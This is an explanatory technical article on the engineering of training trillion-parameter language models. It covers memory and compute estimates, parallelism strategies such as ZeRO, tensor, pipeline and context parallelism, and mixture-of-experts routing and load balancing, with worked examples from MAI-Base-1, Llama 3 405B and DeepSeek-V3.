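# Training trillion-parameter models: the engineering limits, who has the hardware, and what it means for safety

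## What training a trillion-parameter model involves

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters (or weights), which are set during training. The parameters start out random. A computer then runs real text through the model and adjusts every parameter slightly, often hundreds of thousands of times, to improve the predictions. The larger models of 2026 have a trillion parameters or more. Training one usually takes thousands of accelerators running in sync for weeks. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Few organisations own that much hardware, so the engineering affects who can build the most capable systems and how well anyone else can test or regulate them.

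Most developers publish little about training runs of this size. An exception is the Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model and its base model, MAI-Base-1. The base model has 962 billion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. The team trained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs at a single site. These figures are enough to estimate how much memory and time the run needed.

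### One training step

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. MAI-Base-1 has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, and the main phase of its training used sequences of 16,384 tokens. Training repeats the same three-part step many times.

In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a list of 6,656 numbers and passes the lists through 78 layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of parameters and uses an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. At every position, the model then gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how wrong these predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of 4.6.

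The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This calculation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, so the chips must either store them or recompute them.

The optimiser then changes the parameters. MAI-Base-1 used AdamW, a common choice, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: one of its gradient g, and one of the square of that gradient. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, the update for a parameter w is

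m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m / (√v + ε) + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change, λ sets a weak pull towards zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the changes similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. The team raised η to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over about the first 12 billion tokens, then gradually lowered it to a tenth of that.

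The tokens that contribute to one update form a batch. For MAI-Base-1, a batch was 134 million tokens, made up of 8,192 sequences of 16,384 tokens, or an average of one sequence per GPU. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 224,000 updates. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the updates cannot run in parallel. Adding chips can only make each update faster, and all the chips must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next update.

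### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Nearly all of the largest models with published designs have a different structure, the mixture of experts. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes it as a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, together with a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores:

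MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

where x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i, and pᵢ(x) its score. The total parameters are all the weights that the model stores. The active parameters are the smaller number that it uses for any one token.

In MAI-Base-1, 39 of the 78 layers contain 512 experts each, and each token goes to 8 experts in each of those layers. The matrix sizes in *MAI-Thinking-1* imply about 47 million parameters per expert, or about 942 billion across all the experts. Every token uses the other 20 billion or so parameters (attention, the ordinary layers, the vocabulary) plus about 15 billion in its selected experts, which gives the published 35 billion active parameters. The ratio of total to active parameters is close to 28 to 1, compared with about 18 to 1 for DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that Nvidia uses as its example,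 which has 685 billion total and 37 billion active.

This design separates arithmetic per token from memory use, which rise together in a dense model. The arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory depends on the total number, because any expert may receive the next token and the optimiser has to update all of them.

### How much memory the model needs

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. A standard set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for a 16-bit working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more exact 32-bit copy, and 8 for AdamW's two running averages. The 32-bit copy is needed because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The Microsoft team also accumulated gradients in 32 bits, which brings MAI-Base-1 closer to 18 bytes per parameter.

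The training state for a trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes 16 terabytes. One GB200 GPU has roughly 190 gigabytes of fast memory, so this state alone would fill about 85 GPUs. Running the finished model takes much less memory, since the weights alone take 2 terabytes at 16 bits and less in more compact formats.

Once a model outgrows a single chip, the way chips are grouped and connected matters. A node is a single server, which in Microsoft's older H100 systems holds eight GPUs with fast links between them. A scale-up domain is any group of accelerators joined by very fast links. In the GB200 generation, it is a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which Nvidia sells as the NVL72. Even a full rack has less than 14 terabytes of fast memory, too little for the training state of a trillion parameters. Microsoft's jobs used 64 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, so MAI-Base-1 would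 have run on 128 racks.

Activations need memory in addition to the training state. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, at 4 bytes per number, the numbers passed from one layer to the next take about 0.44 gigabytes. Over 78 layers that is 34 gigabytes, not counting anything computed inside the layers. Once the team had spread the training state over thousands of chips, activations took up most of the memory on each chip. To reduce this, the team recomputed some activations in the backward pass and moved others to the ordinary memory of the host computers.

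### How long the run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A simple rule gives a good estimate of it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations each active parameter requires per token during training. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because it needs two calculations of the same size as the forward pass, one for the gradients of the parameters and one for the gradients of the activations. In a dense model, all parameters are active. Legal compute thresholds are also measured in training operations. The rule leaves out the operations used to compare tokens in attention, which increase with sequence length. In MAI-Base-1 they add a modest amount, since five out of every six attention layers attend over only the most recent 512 tokens.

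The main phase therefore took 6 × 35 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A further phase on 3.55 trillion tokens, which the team calls mid-training, brings the total to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This excludes the experiments beforehand and the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into a reasoning model.

Dividing by the speed of the chips gives the time, but the rated speed is the wrong number to divide by. Nvidia rates a GB200 GPU at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No real run comes near that, because the chips also wait for data, for each other and for operations that involve little arithmetic. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of the rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

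MFU = operations the model needs per step / (time per step × rated speed of all the chips)

Recomputing activations does not count as useful work. MAI-Base-1 ran at an MFU of about 20%, or 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, the main phase would take about 400 years on one GPU and takes about 18 days on 8,192.

The team reports 51 hours of overhead and a goodput (ideal training time divided by actual time) of 90%. Together these imply that the whole run took about 510 hours, or 21 days, of which 19 were productive. The extra day over the estimate is roughly what the omitted attention arithmetic would add. Each update took a little over seven seconds.

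MFU can be well above 20%. Nvidia reports 1,048 trillion operations per second per GB200 GPU in a test with DeepSeek-V3, which is an MFU of 42% by Microsoft's measure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Nvidia's comes from a tuned benchmark and Microsoft's from a three-week run on a different model. Microsoft also deliberately gave up some speed so that it could repeat any run and get a bit-for-bit identical model. At 42%, the same training would take eight or nine days, so an estimate of training time based on an assumed utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

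The usual unit for comparing clusters with different chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same rated speed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same 16-bit arithmetic, so one GB200 GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the MAI-Base-1 cluster as roughly 20,000. The unit doesn't measure memory or the links between GPUs, which often determine whether a cluster can train a given model at all.

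### Why size says little about cost

A parameter count usually means the total, but the formula for training compute uses only the parameters active for each token. A dense model with a trillion parameters uses all of them for every token, so training it on the same 30 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same utilisation, this would take the same cluster about 500 days instead of 18.

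Developers also choose how many tokens to train on. MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is about 100 to 200 for models of this kind. The team went well past that because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Training a model of the same size on 150 tokens per active parameter would have taken about a sixth of the compute.

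Other published runs show that the GPU time used in training can be far out of proportion to a model's size. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, so it needs almost as much computation per token as MAI-Base-1. Its developers planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are similar to Microsoft's. That is 36,000 GPU-days, against about 174,000 for the main phase of MAI-Base-1, and at Microsoft's utilisation it would be enough for only some 7 or 8 trillion tokens. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, also has a trillion parameters, but 49 billion of them are active. It took roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs of the same generation, or about 240,000 GPU-days, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The two months may include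 later phases of training, so the comparison with Microsoft is loose.

A trillion parameters is no longer exceptional. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* calls the company's own model "medium-sized". As of late 2026, the largest model with a published size is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion total parameters. Kimi's launch post of July 2026 describes it as the first open model to reach that size. According to its model card, 104 billion parameters are active and each token goes to 16 of 896 experts. Alibaba (2026) announced the next largest, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active. The last two columns below apply this section's rules of thumb to each model.

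| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training state at 16 bytes per parameter | FLOP per training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 45 TB | 6.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 38 TB | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 26 TB | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 16 TB | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
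| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 16 TB | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| MAI-Base-1 | 962 billion | 35 billion | 15 TB | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 11 TB | 2.0 × 10¹¹ |

The memory column is approximate. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average per parameter instead of the two AdamW keeps, so the figure for that model is probably closer to 34 terabytes.

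OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and the numbers in circulation are rumour. Outsiders do estimate training compute. In December 2026, the highest estimate on Our World in Data's chart, which uses data from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about 150 times the compute used in the main phase of training MAI-Base-1, and would take Microsoft's 8,192 GPUs about seven years. Epoch's database has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

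## Splitting one model across many chips

The training state of a trillion-parameter model fills the memory of about 85 GPUs, so developers have to divide every update among many chips. They usually combine several methods, each of which adds communication or idle time. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying a matrix of parameters by a matrix of activations for many tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) that one such multiplication can be split only by tokens, which is data parallelism, or by the rows and columns of the parameter matrix, which is tensor parallelism. Any further division has to put different matrices on different chips, as pipeline parallelism does with layers and expert parallelism does with experts. Context parallelism is a variant of splitting by tokens that divides a single long sequence.

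### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different sequences from the batch. Each chip computes gradients from only its own sequences, but the optimiser needs the total. The chips compute this total with an all-reduce, an exchange that sums values across all the chips and leaves every chip with the result.

Suppose that N chips each hold a gradient of G numbers. They can cut the gradient into N equal pieces and pass the pieces around a ring. At each step, every chip receives one piece from its neighbour and adds its own values. After N − 1 steps, each chip holds the finished sum for one piece and has received G(N − 1)/N numbers. This half of the exchange is a reduce-scatter. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another N − 1 steps, an all-gather, which costs the same again:

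numbers received per chip = 2G(N − 1)/N ≈ 2G

Each chip therefore receives about two numbers for every number in the gradient. No other pattern of passing partial sums between chips can reduce this. For any one number, at least N − 1 messages have to arrive before any chip can hold the full sum, and the other N − 1 chips then need one more message each. Network switches that do the additions themselves can cut the traffic by about half. Microsoft turned off this feature on the links inside its racks to keep its runs exactly repeatable, because the order of additions affects rounding.

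With a fixed batch, doubling the number of chips halves the computation each one does between exchanges but barely changes the traffic per chip. At some point the exchange takes longer than the computation it can overlap with. A larger batch gives each chip more work, but batches can't grow indefinitely without wasting computation. The method also reaches its limit when each chip has only one sequence, as in MAI-Base-1. Using more GPUs for that run would have required a larger batch, shorter sequences or another way of dividing the work.

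### Sharding the training state

Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO, a method Microsoft researchers published in 2020, removes this duplication in three steps.

ZeRO-1 divides the optimiser's data, which accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes, among the chips. Halfway through the all-reduce, each chip holds the summed gradient for one slice of the parameters. The chip updates only that slice, and the all-gather then distributes new weights instead of gradients, so the number of values exchanged stays the same. ZeRO-2 also has each chip keep only its own slice of the gradients. ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well, so the chips must gather each layer's weights shortly before using them and can discard them afterwards. Developers often call ZeRO-3 fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP.

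| Method | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | One trillion parameters, 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 16 | 16 TB per chip |
| ZeRO-1 | 4 + 12/N | 4 TB per chip |
| ZeRO-2 | 2 + 14/N | 2 TB per chip |
| ZeRO-3 (FSDP) | 16/N | 16 GB per chip |

Only ZeRO-3 makes a trillion parameters fit without another method. But the chips must gather the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so each chip receives about three numbers per parameter instead of two. If a chip processes its share of the batch in several portions, it may have to gather the weights again for each one.

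*MAI-Thinking-1* reports that Microsoft first trained the final design with ZeRO-3, but the extra gathering left the backward pass waiting for the network. The team could use ZeRO-2 instead because it split the experts across the 64 GPUs in each rack, so each GPU had to keep at most about 70 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for its own experts and the 20 billion parameters that every token uses. The team made room for these weights by moving activations off the GPUs. Each GPU processed its share of the batch in one portion, so ZeRO-2 needed no more communication than ZeRO-1. With ZeRO-2, the run reached its MFU of about 20%.

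Traffic between racks was still heavy because every GPU had to combine gradients for nearly 15 billion expert parameters with its counterparts in the other racks. In an earlier version of the model, with 600 billion parameters on 4,096 GPUs, data-parallel communication was one of three main bottlenecks. Letting the network hardware read GPU memory directly made that version about 10% faster.

### Tensor parallelism

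Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices. In a feed-forward layer, the model multiplies a token's list of numbers x by a matrix A, applies a simple function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Each chip can take a block of A's columns and the matching block of B's rows:

f(xA)B = Σᵢ f(xAᵢ)Bᵢ

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the blocks on chip i. Because f doesn't mix numbers from different blocks, each chip can compute its term of the sum independently, and the chips need an all-reduce only to add the terms. Attention splits similarly, since it consists of many parallel units called heads. Nvidia's Megatron-LM introduced this scheme for large language models in 2019. A layer with attention and a feed-forward part needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

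These exchanges carry activations, so their size grows with the number of tokens, and the next calculation usually can't start until they finish. Tensor parallelism therefore works well only over very fast links and rarely extends beyond one scale-up domain.

Splitting also makes the matrices smaller, and chips are less efficient at multiplying small matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs square matrices about 900 numbers wide. With smaller ones, the chip takes longer to fetch the numbers from memory than to multiply them. The experts in MAI-Base-1 have an inner width of 5,120, so an eight-way split would leave slices only 640 wide. Microsoft used tensor parallelism for the attention and vocabulary matrices but kept each expert whole, which Nvidia also recommends.

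### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism places consecutive layers on different chips, or groups of chips, called stages. Each stage sends the next one only the activations at the boundary between them, so traffic is small. The main drawback is idle time, because only one stage would be working at any moment if the whole batch moved through the layers together.

Google's GPipe, published in 2019, reduces the waiting by cutting the batch into micro-batches that follow each other through the stages. With p stages and m micro-batches, the last stage waits p − 1 time slots for its first micro-batch and then works for m slots. The other stages wait just as long in total, partly before their work and partly after it, and the backward pass repeats the pattern in reverse. The share of time that each stage spends idle is therefore

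idle fraction = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 16 stages, this is 48% for 16 micro-batches and 19% for 64.

The batch size limits how many micro-batches each copy of the pipeline can have. The number is the batch size divided by the number of data-parallel copies and by the size of each micro-batch, so adding copies leaves fewer for each. Shrinking the micro-batches provides more of them, until each contains a single sequence, but the chips have to read their weights from memory again for every one. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reports that single-sequence micro-batches usually gave the fastest training. Larger ones lengthened the idle periods and took up memory that the developers then had to recover in other ways.

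Another remedy is to interleave the layers, a technique that Megatron-LM's developers described in 2021. In a model with 128 layers and 16 stages, the first stage would normally hold layers 1 to 8. With two chunks per stage, it holds layers 1 to 4 and 65 to 68, and every micro-batch passes through all the stages twice. Each time slot is half as long, so the last stage receives its first work in half the time. With v chunks per stage, and at least as many micro-batches as stages, the formula becomes

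idle fraction = (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, using four chunks per stage reduces the idle fraction from 48% to 19%, as much as using four times as many micro-batches would. It also roughly quadruples the traffic between stages, which is usually acceptable because there was little traffic to begin with.

A schedule that Qi and colleagues published in 2024 can remove the idle time completely. In the backward pass, the preceding stage needs the activation gradients to continue, but not the parameter gradients, so the schedule postpones computing the parameter gradients and uses that work to fill the gaps. It needs at least 2p − 1 micro-batches, or 31 for 16 stages, and about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible on large clusters, where they expect memory to be abundant, but Microsoft's difficulty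 fitting activations on 8,192 GPUs suggests that it can matter.

### A worked example: Llama 3 405B

Meta combined these methods to train Llama 3 405B, a dense model it released in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the training ran on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs in servers of eight. Tensor parallelism divided each layer among the eight GPUs of a server, 16 servers formed a pipeline, and 128 copies of the pipeline ran side by side. A full batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16 sequences per pipeline.

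*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the weights, gradients and optimiser data for this model at about 7.3 terabytes. If these are split across the 128 GPUs of one pipeline, each GPU holds 57 gigabytes, out of the 80 available on an H100. Optimiser data take up 38 of those 57 gigabytes. Meta used FSDP to split the optimiser data across the 128 pipelines as well, which reduced them to 0.3 gigabytes per GPU and left much more room for activations.

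The model's dimensions give a rough figure for the traffic of each method:

| Method | What each GPU receives | Amount per update |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8-way | Sums of activations | about 240 GB |
| Pipeline, 16-way | Activations and their gradients | 1 to 9 GB, depending on interleaving |
| Data, 128-way | Gradients, in 32 bits | 12.7 GB |
| Data, 128-way | Updated weights, in 16 bits | 6.3 GB |

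Each GPU holds about 3.2 billion parameters, so it has 12.7 gigabytes of gradients to exchange. Meta's links between servers carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, so this exchange takes about a quarter of a second. At the speed Meta reports, a whole update takes a little over six seconds, and the GPUs can do much of the exchange while they compute. If every GPU held the full model, its gradients would total 1.6 terabytes and take more than half a minute to exchange.

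The tensor-parallel traffic would take nearly five seconds over the same links, and the GPUs could do little else in the meantime. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, where the links are much faster. It ran the pipelines and the data-parallel exchange over the slower network, with data parallelism spanning the longest distances because it tolerates delays best.

With 16 stages and 16 single-sequence micro-batches, the GPUs would have been idle 48% of the time without interleaving, capping MFU at 52%. Meta used interleaving and reached an MFU of 41%. The model has 126 layers, eight per stage except for the first and last, which have seven each to make room for the vocabulary matrices. If each layer were its own chunk, the GPUs would be idle about 10% of the time.

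Meta also ran the model on 8,192 GPUs, with 64 pipelines and 32 sequences for each, and measured an MFU of 43%. It attributes the drop to 41% on the larger cluster to having fewer sequences per pipeline. The formula supports this, since with one layer per chunk, halving the sequences raises the idle fraction from about 5.5% to 10.5%, enough to lower MFU from 43% to 41%.

### Context parallelism

In the last part of training, Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens so the model could handle long documents. A batch of the same number of tokens then held only 128 sequences, one for each pipeline, and a 16-stage pipeline with a single micro-batch is idle 94% of the time without interleaving. Each sequence also produced 16 times as many activations. Meta therefore split each sequence across 16 groups of GPUs and cut the number of data-parallel copies from 128 to 8, so each copy again had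 16 sequences.

Most of a model's operations treat each token separately, so they need no communication when a sequence is split across GPUs. Attention is the exception because each token uses information from the tokens before it, stored in lists of numbers called keys and values. In Meta's version, the GPUs gather the keys and values of the whole sequence before computing attention for their own tokens. Llama 3's 128 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so each GPU needs only about 67 megabytes per layer for a full-length sequence. The traffic grows in proportion to sequence length, while the arithmetic of attention grows with its square, so longer sequences involve less traffic relative to arithmetic.

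Each token attends to the tokens before it, so cutting a sequence into 16 consecutive parts would have given the GPUs with later parts far more work than those with earlier ones. Meta instead cut it into 32 parts and paired the first with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. MFU with the longest sequences was 38%, only three points lower than before.

Microsoft used a different method, known as Ulysses. Just before attention, the chips perform an all-to-all, an exchange in which every chip sends different data to every other chip. It leaves each chip with the whole sequence but only some of the attention heads. A further exchange afterwards restores the division by tokens. The number of heads limits how many chips can share a sequence this way. MAI-Base-1 needed the method only for long-context training after the main phase. At shorter lengths, context parallelism adds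 communication without much attention arithmetic to hide it. (Some papers use the name "sequence parallelism" for this. In Megatron-LM, that term means splitting the operations between tensor-parallel matrices by token, to save memory.)

### Recomputing and offloading activations

Pipeline parallelism does little to reduce activation memory. Each stage has fewer layers, but the early stages must hold activations for several micro-batches at once while they wait for the backward pass. Expert parallelism doesn't help either, because it doesn't reduce the number of tokens each GPU handles. In Nvidia's example, DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs needs 199.5 gigabytes per GPU before any memory-saving techniques, and activations account for 131 of them.

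Recomputing activations in the backward pass saves memory but adds arithmetic. Recomputing all of them takes another forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also repeats the communication that takes tokens to their experts. Developers therefore prefer to recompute only results that are large but take little computation to produce. Nvidia saved 42 gigabytes per GPU this way in the DeepSeek-V3 example, 30 of them from a single step that expands compressed data for attention. It says such selective schemes add less than 5% to the computation.

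Offloading frees GPU memory by copying activations to the host computer's memory during the forward pass and fetching them back in time for the backward pass. This uses bandwidth, but GPUs have separate hardware for copying, so it barely slows training as long as each transfer finishes while the GPU is busy with other calculations. In a test with DeepSeek-V3, offloading reduced memory use from 169 to 151 gigabytes per GPU and slowed training by 1.6%.

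Saving memory can make training faster overall, even when the method used slows some of the work, because the freed memory allows a faster layout. Offloading let Nvidia train Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, without tensor parallelism and with its experts spread over more GPUs. This layout was 15% faster and used nearly the same amount of memory. Microsoft's return to ZeRO-2 is a similar case, though it also used recomputation. Meta needed no recomputation for Llama 3 at 8,192 tokens, partly because its software freed the memory held by each activation as soon as that activation was no longer needed.

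### Choosing a layout

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how the best mix of data, pipeline and tensor parallelism changes with the size of the cluster. For a dense model with a fixed batch, total traffic rises in proportion to the number of data-parallel copies and pipeline stages, but only with the square root of the number of tensor-parallel slices if the chips divide the matrices along both rows and columns. Traffic is then lowest when the numbers of copies and stages each grow with the fourth root of the cluster size and the number of slices grows with its square root. A cluster 16 times larger would have twice as many copies and stages and four times as many slices. The calculation ignores idle time and differences in link speed, which in practice limit tensor parallelism to far fewer slices.

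In practice, engineers search for a layout, often with software that estimates speed and memory use before anyone runs the model. Meta built such a tool for Llama 3, and Amazon released one in 2026. To test Amazon's tool, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured MFU for mixture-of-experts models under many layouts, on up to 512 B200 GPUs. For the largest model in these tests, with 18 billion active parameters, the best layout was up to 3.1 times as fast as the worst. For the smallest, with 700 million, the factor was 2.1. The ratio of micro-batches to pipeline stages accounted for almost all of the difference. With 16 stages, MFU rose as the ratio increased from 0.25 to 1, and it levelled off from a ratio of about 4.

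The idle-time formula gives a similar result. Without interleaving, a 16-stage pipeline does useful work 21% of the time at a ratio of 0.25 and 81% of the time at a ratio of 4, a factor of 3.8. The measurements also show that the other choices mattered much less. Sarkar and colleagues recommend at least four micro-batches per stage, but only for conditions like theirs: servers of eight GPUs, no tensor or context parallelism, and spare memory. In the 16-stage tests, MFU levelled off at only 10 to 12%, so their software was losing a lot of time in other ways.

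Llama 3 had a ratio of just 1 and still reached 41%, because interleaving had the same effect as extra micro-batches. MAI-Base-1's published layout for the main phase avoids the problem by using no pipeline, only data parallelism between racks and expert parallelism within them. Dividing the experts among each rack's 64 GPUs, together with ZeRO-2 and offloading, let the model fit in memory.

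## Mixture-of-experts models and the traffic they create

Nearly all trillion-parameter models with published designs are mixtures of experts, mainly because extra experts improve a model without adding much arithmetic per token. *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that, when each token is sent to 8 experts, a model with 256 experts per layer needed about 19% more training compute to reach the loss of a model with 512, and about 35% more to match one with 1,024. Sarkar and colleagues found the same trend by fitting a formula for loss to roughly 150 training runs. For a fixed amount of training compute, the predicted loss fell as the share of inactive parameters rose, throughout the range they covered.

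Adding experts to a model increases the memory and communication it needs. A larger dense model also needs more chips, but the added arithmetic keeps them in use. Extra experts require more chips while adding almost no arithmetic, so the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

### One layer in four steps

Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Each layer of MAI-Base-1 has 512 experts, and each rack holds a complete set, with 8 experts from each layer on each of its 64 GPUs. Each GPU has its own tokens, most of which need experts on other GPUs.

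The layer starts by routing. The router has a list of parameters wᵢ for each expert. It multiplies this list by the token's own list of numbers x, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x

pᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The token goes to the K experts with the highest probabilities. Training adjusts the router's parameters along with all the others.

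In the dispatch step, each GPU sorts its tokens by expert and sends them to the GPUs that hold those experts, in an all-to-all exchange. The receiving GPUs run each expert on the tokens that arrived for it. A second all-to-all exchange then returns the outputs, and the layer adds them, weighted by pᵢ. The backward pass sends gradients along the same routes in reverse, which takes two more exchanges.

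MAI-Base-1 has 39 expert layers and needs at least 156 of these exchanges per update. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 and needs 232 per micro-batch. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, which GPUs can run while other data are in transit. Microsoft found that a shared expert brought little or no benefit in its own design.

### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

The layer can't finish until the busiest GPU does, so uneven routing leaves the other GPUs idle. Routing tends to become uneven without correction. *Piper* (Dash and Wang, 2026) describes the feedback loop, in which an expert that happens to receive more tokens also receives more training, becomes more useful and attracts still more tokens.

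A common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

balance loss = α · E · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of assignments that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and α is a small constant. With a perfectly even load the penalty equals α, and it grows as the router concentrates on a few experts. Another method adds a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. The bias affects which experts process a token, but not how much weight their outputs get.

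The Microsoft team found that the choice between these methods mattered much less than which tokens it counted when measuring the load. It counts the entire batch of 134 million tokens. Balancing each GPU's tokens separately would push the router to spread even a single long computer program across all the experts, which works against specialisation. But an even load over the batch doesn't guarantee an even load in each rack, which has its own copy of the experts and processes only 64 of the 8,192 sequences.

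Routing can be badly uneven from the first update. In an untrained model, attention roughly averages the preceding tokens, so the router receives similar inputs for different tokens and sends them to the same experts. *MAI-Thinking-1* gives an example in which the busiest expert received about four times the average load. Changing the starting values so that attention initially contributes nothing reduced this to 1.6 times.

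Developers can also move experts instead of tokens. Dash and Wang let GPUs that share a layer swap experts during training, so that each GPU holds a mix of popular and unpopular ones. Reassigning every expert in one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would mean sending 21 gigabytes per GPU, which takes 0.4 seconds over fast links. A few swaps are usually enough, and Dash and Wang put the overhead at under 5% of training time. Swapping evens out the work across GPUs but doesn't help experts that receive too few tokens to learn much.

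### Dropping tokens or processing them all

Some imbalance always remains, and there are two ways to deal with it. The first sets a limit on the number of tokens each expert accepts:

capacity = c × (number of tokens × K / E)

The expression in brackets is the average load, so c = 2 leaves room for twice the average. Tokens over an expert's limit skip that expert and continue to the next layer. Every expert then has an input of fixed size, which makes memory use predictable and lets GPUs replay a prerecorded sequence of operations. But the GPUs have to fill unused places with padding, and with c = 2, half the places are unused on average. Dropping tokens can also leak information during training, because whether an expert has room for a token may depend on later tokens in the text.

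The alternative, dropless routing, processes every token. It wastes nothing on padding, but the GPUs must exchange token counts before they exchange the tokens themselves, and a sudden increase in tokens sent to one expert can exhaust a GPU's memory. Microsoft started with a limit of c = 2 and later switched to dropless routing. To limit memory use, its software can process an overloaded layer in several rounds, each with a fixed maximum number of tokens. The team also found that imposing a token limit could change the results of comparisons between balancing methods, even when the model dropped few tokens.

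### Three limits that affect each other

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* groups the difficulties of training these models under memory, communication and inefficient computation. Megatron Core is Nvidia's open-source training software, and most of the paper's measurements come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.

Memory is tight because the chips must hold every expert, plus a copy of each token's data for each expert that processes the token. Some ways of saving memory have no drawback. An expert's last step is to multiply its intermediate result by a matrix, and the layer then multiplies the output by the router's pᵢ. Applying pᵢ before the matrix gives the same answer, and the GPU no longer has to store the expert's output for the backward pass. In Nvidia's example this saves 26 gigabytes per GPU.

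The share of training time spent on communication depends heavily on the links between GPUs. When 64 GPUs in a single NVL72 rack share the experts, communication takes about 20% of training time before any optimisation, compared with 40 to 60% when the 64 GPUs are H100s in eight separate servers.

Mixture-of-experts models use GPUs less efficiently because they split the computation into small pieces. A GPU with 4,096 tokens has an average of only 128 for each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, but it needs thousands per expert to reach full speed. Expert parallelism helps because pooling the tokens of 64 GPUs gives each expert about 8,000, but many small operations remain. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than half in DeepSeek-V3, and sorting and routing tokens add about 9% to the time of each layer even after optimisation.

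Easing one limit often makes another worse. Running the exchanges between GPUs at the same time as other work requires extra memory for buffers. Calculating with 8-bit numbers saves memory and time, but the GPUs may then finish operations faster than the host computer's processor can issue new ones. This delay in issuing operations was the main bottleneck in Nvidia's tests on GB200 racks, while communication was the main bottleneck on H100 servers, so the engineers had to tune the same model quite differently on the two systems.

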